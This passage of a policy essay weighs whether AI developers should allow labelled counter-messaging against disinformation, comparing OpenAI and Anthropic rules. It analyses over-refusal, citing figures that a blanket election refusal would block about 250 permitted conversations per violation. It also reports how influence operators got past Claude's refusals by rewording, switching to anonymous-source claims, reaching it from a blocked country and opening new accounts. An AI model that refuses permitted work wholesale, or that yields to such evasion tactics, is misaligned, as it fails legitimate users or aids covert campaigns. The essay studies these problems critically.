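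A developer doesn't have to decide whether such people are sincere, because the thousand accounts, false authors and invented allegations broke the rules whatever their purpose. Judging the methods is also more reliable than judging the wording of a request, because operators change the wording. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder language and carried on. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

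### The case for refusing

Some people would have models refuse all automated public argument. One reason is that a model often can't tell who is right. Chatbots repeated the false accusation against Talarico the morning after it appeared, so an agent built on one of them might have "corrected" people who were telling the truth. Another is that a model can't tell who is asking, since a county official and an impostor can type the same request.

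This is a good reason to refuse when the facts are unsettled, but it doesn't justify refusing everything. The official can supply the count and a link to the records, and the agent can stay silent when it has no source. Someone posing as an official could supply a false count, but requiring the agent to name its operator would at least let readers and journalists check with the office.

The same tool also serves both sides. The French agency's software rewrote single news stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, and IntelEye's agents posted both for and against Netanyahu. A developer that permits rebuttals can't permit only the deserved ones. If both sides use its model openly, though, evidence from debates between AIs suggests readers may be better informed than if they had heard only the misleading side. The greater danger is the volume of messages, which platforms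 can limit more easily than a model that writes one reply at a time.

The third reason is the hardest to answer. Unlike a newspaper's mistake, which affects its own readers, a mistake in a widely used model can appear in thousands of conversations at once. If a hundred counties built their agents on the same model, and it misread a new federal rule on postal ballots, voters who checked one county's answer against another's would get the same wrong answer. A developer with political preferences could do more harm by making its model argue slightly better for one side.

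A developer that bars rebuttals in every country still influences every debate, in favour of whoever spoke first. It could limit its influence by applying the same published rules to all sides and letting outsiders test whether the model helps left-wing and right-wing groups equally well. Deployers can help by using different models, so that one company's error doesn't reach everyone.

A general refusal would also turn away many people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. If all the violations came in election conversations, refusing to discuss elections would have blocked roughly 250 permitted conversations for each violation. The figures don't measure how much harm each violation did,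 and one busy operator can do a lot of harm. But they suggest that developers should refuse particular methods rather than a whole subject.

### Do open-weight models make refusal pointless?

The usual argument for permission is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, so refusals mainly affect defenders. In an early example from January 2024, OpenAI cut off the start-up behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. The campaigns that The New York Times exposed in 2026 and the Russian network CopyCop also used open-weight models.

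But the September report suggests that switching models has drawbacks for operators. The Iranian operators went to some trouble to reach Claude from a country where it is blocked, and the Bangladeshi operator kept opening new accounts. Both could have downloaded a model instead. Perhaps they found Claude better or easier to use.

Defenders can download open models too, so the argument depends on which side finds it harder to switch. In the contest model, the side with cheaper messages gets more of the attention. As an invented example, suppose both sides start with a cost of 1 per message. Switching to an open model raises an attacker's cost by 10 percent, because it already employs engineers, and a small charity's by 50 percent, because it doesn't.

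| Developers' policy | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Attacker's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Refuse both sides | 1.1 | 1.5 | 58% |
| Refuse only deceptive methods | 1.1 | 1.0 | 48% |

A general refusal helps the attacker here only because the charity finds switching harder. If switching raised both sides' costs by 10 percent, they would still split the attention equally. Refusing only deceptive methods helps an honest defender in either case, because the defender doesn't need them.

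A defender who used an open model would probably lose little in writing quality. A small open-weight model with extra training matched a much larger commercial one in the British persuasion experiments, and a reply that gives a ballot count depends more on accurate records than on eloquence. Running the model is a bigger obstacle. Two engineers took two months to build CounterCloud, which is manageable for a health ministry but not for five volunteers. The defender would also lose the developer's monitoring, so no outside company would be watching the account if someone broke into the agent and made it post lies.

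Refusing counter-messaging would therefore cause large institutions some inconvenience, but it might force small groups to give up. This gives developers a reason to permit counter-messaging by honest groups. They can still keep the rules against fake personas, since honest groups don't use fake personas.

Researchers are an exception, because they sometimes need to imitate a deceptive campaign to study it. Anthropic bans building tools for deceptive campaigns, so a project like CounterCloud would probably break its policy today. The company lets vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but the policy lists no such programme for research on influence campaigns. A programme that kept simulated posts off public platforms would allow this research at little risk.

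### Do safeguards weaken honest replies?

Even when a model agrees to help, its safeguards could make the reply worse. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, tested this on replies to hate speech. They chose an early version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, because it had so little safety training that it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 test prompts. This let them add a safeguard and see what changed.

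The model wrote two-sentence replies to arguments from a white supremacist forum, sometimes with the safeguard and sometimes without it. The safeguard was a short standing instruction to respond with care, respect and truth, avoid harmful or negative content, and promote fairness and positivity. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies.

Replies written with the safeguard had fewer supporting arguments and weaker logic, and readers didn't find them any safer than replies written without it. Bonaldi and colleagues also found that the model did better when it attacked the hateful parts of a message or the stereotype behind it than when it answered the whole message. A model told to be positive may tend to condemn hatred in general terms, which gives an undecided reader little to think about.

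This is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was small and the safeguard was one paragraph of instructions. The volunteers also judged the quality of the arguments, not whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Costello and colleagues tested a more promising safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate information. It weakened arguments for conspiracy theories much more than arguments against them.

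A safeguard that tells a model to be positive makes it harder for the model to say that a claim is wrong and why, while one that tells it to be accurate mostly hinders people who need false claims. Developers should therefore test their safeguards on honest rebuttals as well as on harmful requests. They could send a model the same batch of false posts under different safeguards, then count how often it refuses, how many relevant factual claims it makes and how many of those are true.

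### Six requests

The table applies the current rules to six requests. The rulings are interpretations, because neither company has published decisions on cases like these.

| Request | Likely ruling by OpenAI | Likely ruling by Anthropic | Strongest objection to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident wants a draft reply to the false gardener, to post personally | Allowed | Allowed | The resident may post the draft without checking it |
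| A charity wants a labelled bot that corrects false claims about voting | Probably allowed, unless the replies amount to spam or support a candidate | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI and doesn't hide its sponsor | It could correct only one side's errors and still follow every rule |
| A health agency wants a service that answers vaccine rumours | Allowed for general information | Allowed for general information, but a qualified person must review personal medical advice | The agency could use it to contradict critics who turn out to be right |
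| A party wants a labelled bot that rebuts attacks on its candidate | Banned | Probably allowed if accurate and open about the party | OpenAI's ban silences an honest speaker, while Anthropic's permission favours parties that can afford more replies |
| An activist wants a thousand invented citizens to post true corrections | Banned | Banned | Some activists can't safely speak under their own names |
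| A government wants to answer a rival's propaganda in another country | May need approval, and can't interfere in elections | Allowed if open and accurate, banned if covert, unless a government contract changes the restrictions | A favoured government may get permission that others can't |

The health agency's service could move from general information to personal medical advice within one conversation. It might explain that regulators have approved a vaccine, and the person might then mention a heart condition and ask whether to skip the second dose. Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the answer to that question first, and OpenAI requires a licensed professional's involvement in tailored advice of this kind. The agent could instead refer the person to a doctor.

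The companies disagree most clearly about the party's bot. OpenAI's caution made sense while nobody knew how persuasive such systems were, and the later experiments showed that they can sway voters. But the ban also stops a party from answering lies about its candidate as fast as an opponent can spread them. A narrower rule would let a party run one labelled account that answers only factual claims about its candidates and policies, with a limit on replies per thread. OpenAI could try this in a local election first and publish the results.

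The companies rightly agree that their models should not invent a thousand citizens, since the objection about safety only justifies hiding a name. But Anthropic's wording may also prohibit the more careful dissident's single labelled account, which admits that its operators can't give their names, because a literal reading would treat this as intentionally concealing its sponsorship. An exception for operators whose identity a trusted press freedom group has confirmed would protect such people without helping a ministry that poses as them.

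The companies' responses to government requests are the least predictable, because both companies can make exceptions. OpenAI reviews national security and intelligence uses case by case. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and its usage policy doesn't list the rules that such a contract can relax. The American military ran a secret campaign against a Chinese vaccine, so foreign audiences have reason to ask whether an exception could cover something similar. Each company could answer without revealing secrets by stating publicly that no government contract permits fake personas or hidden sponsorship in messages to the public.
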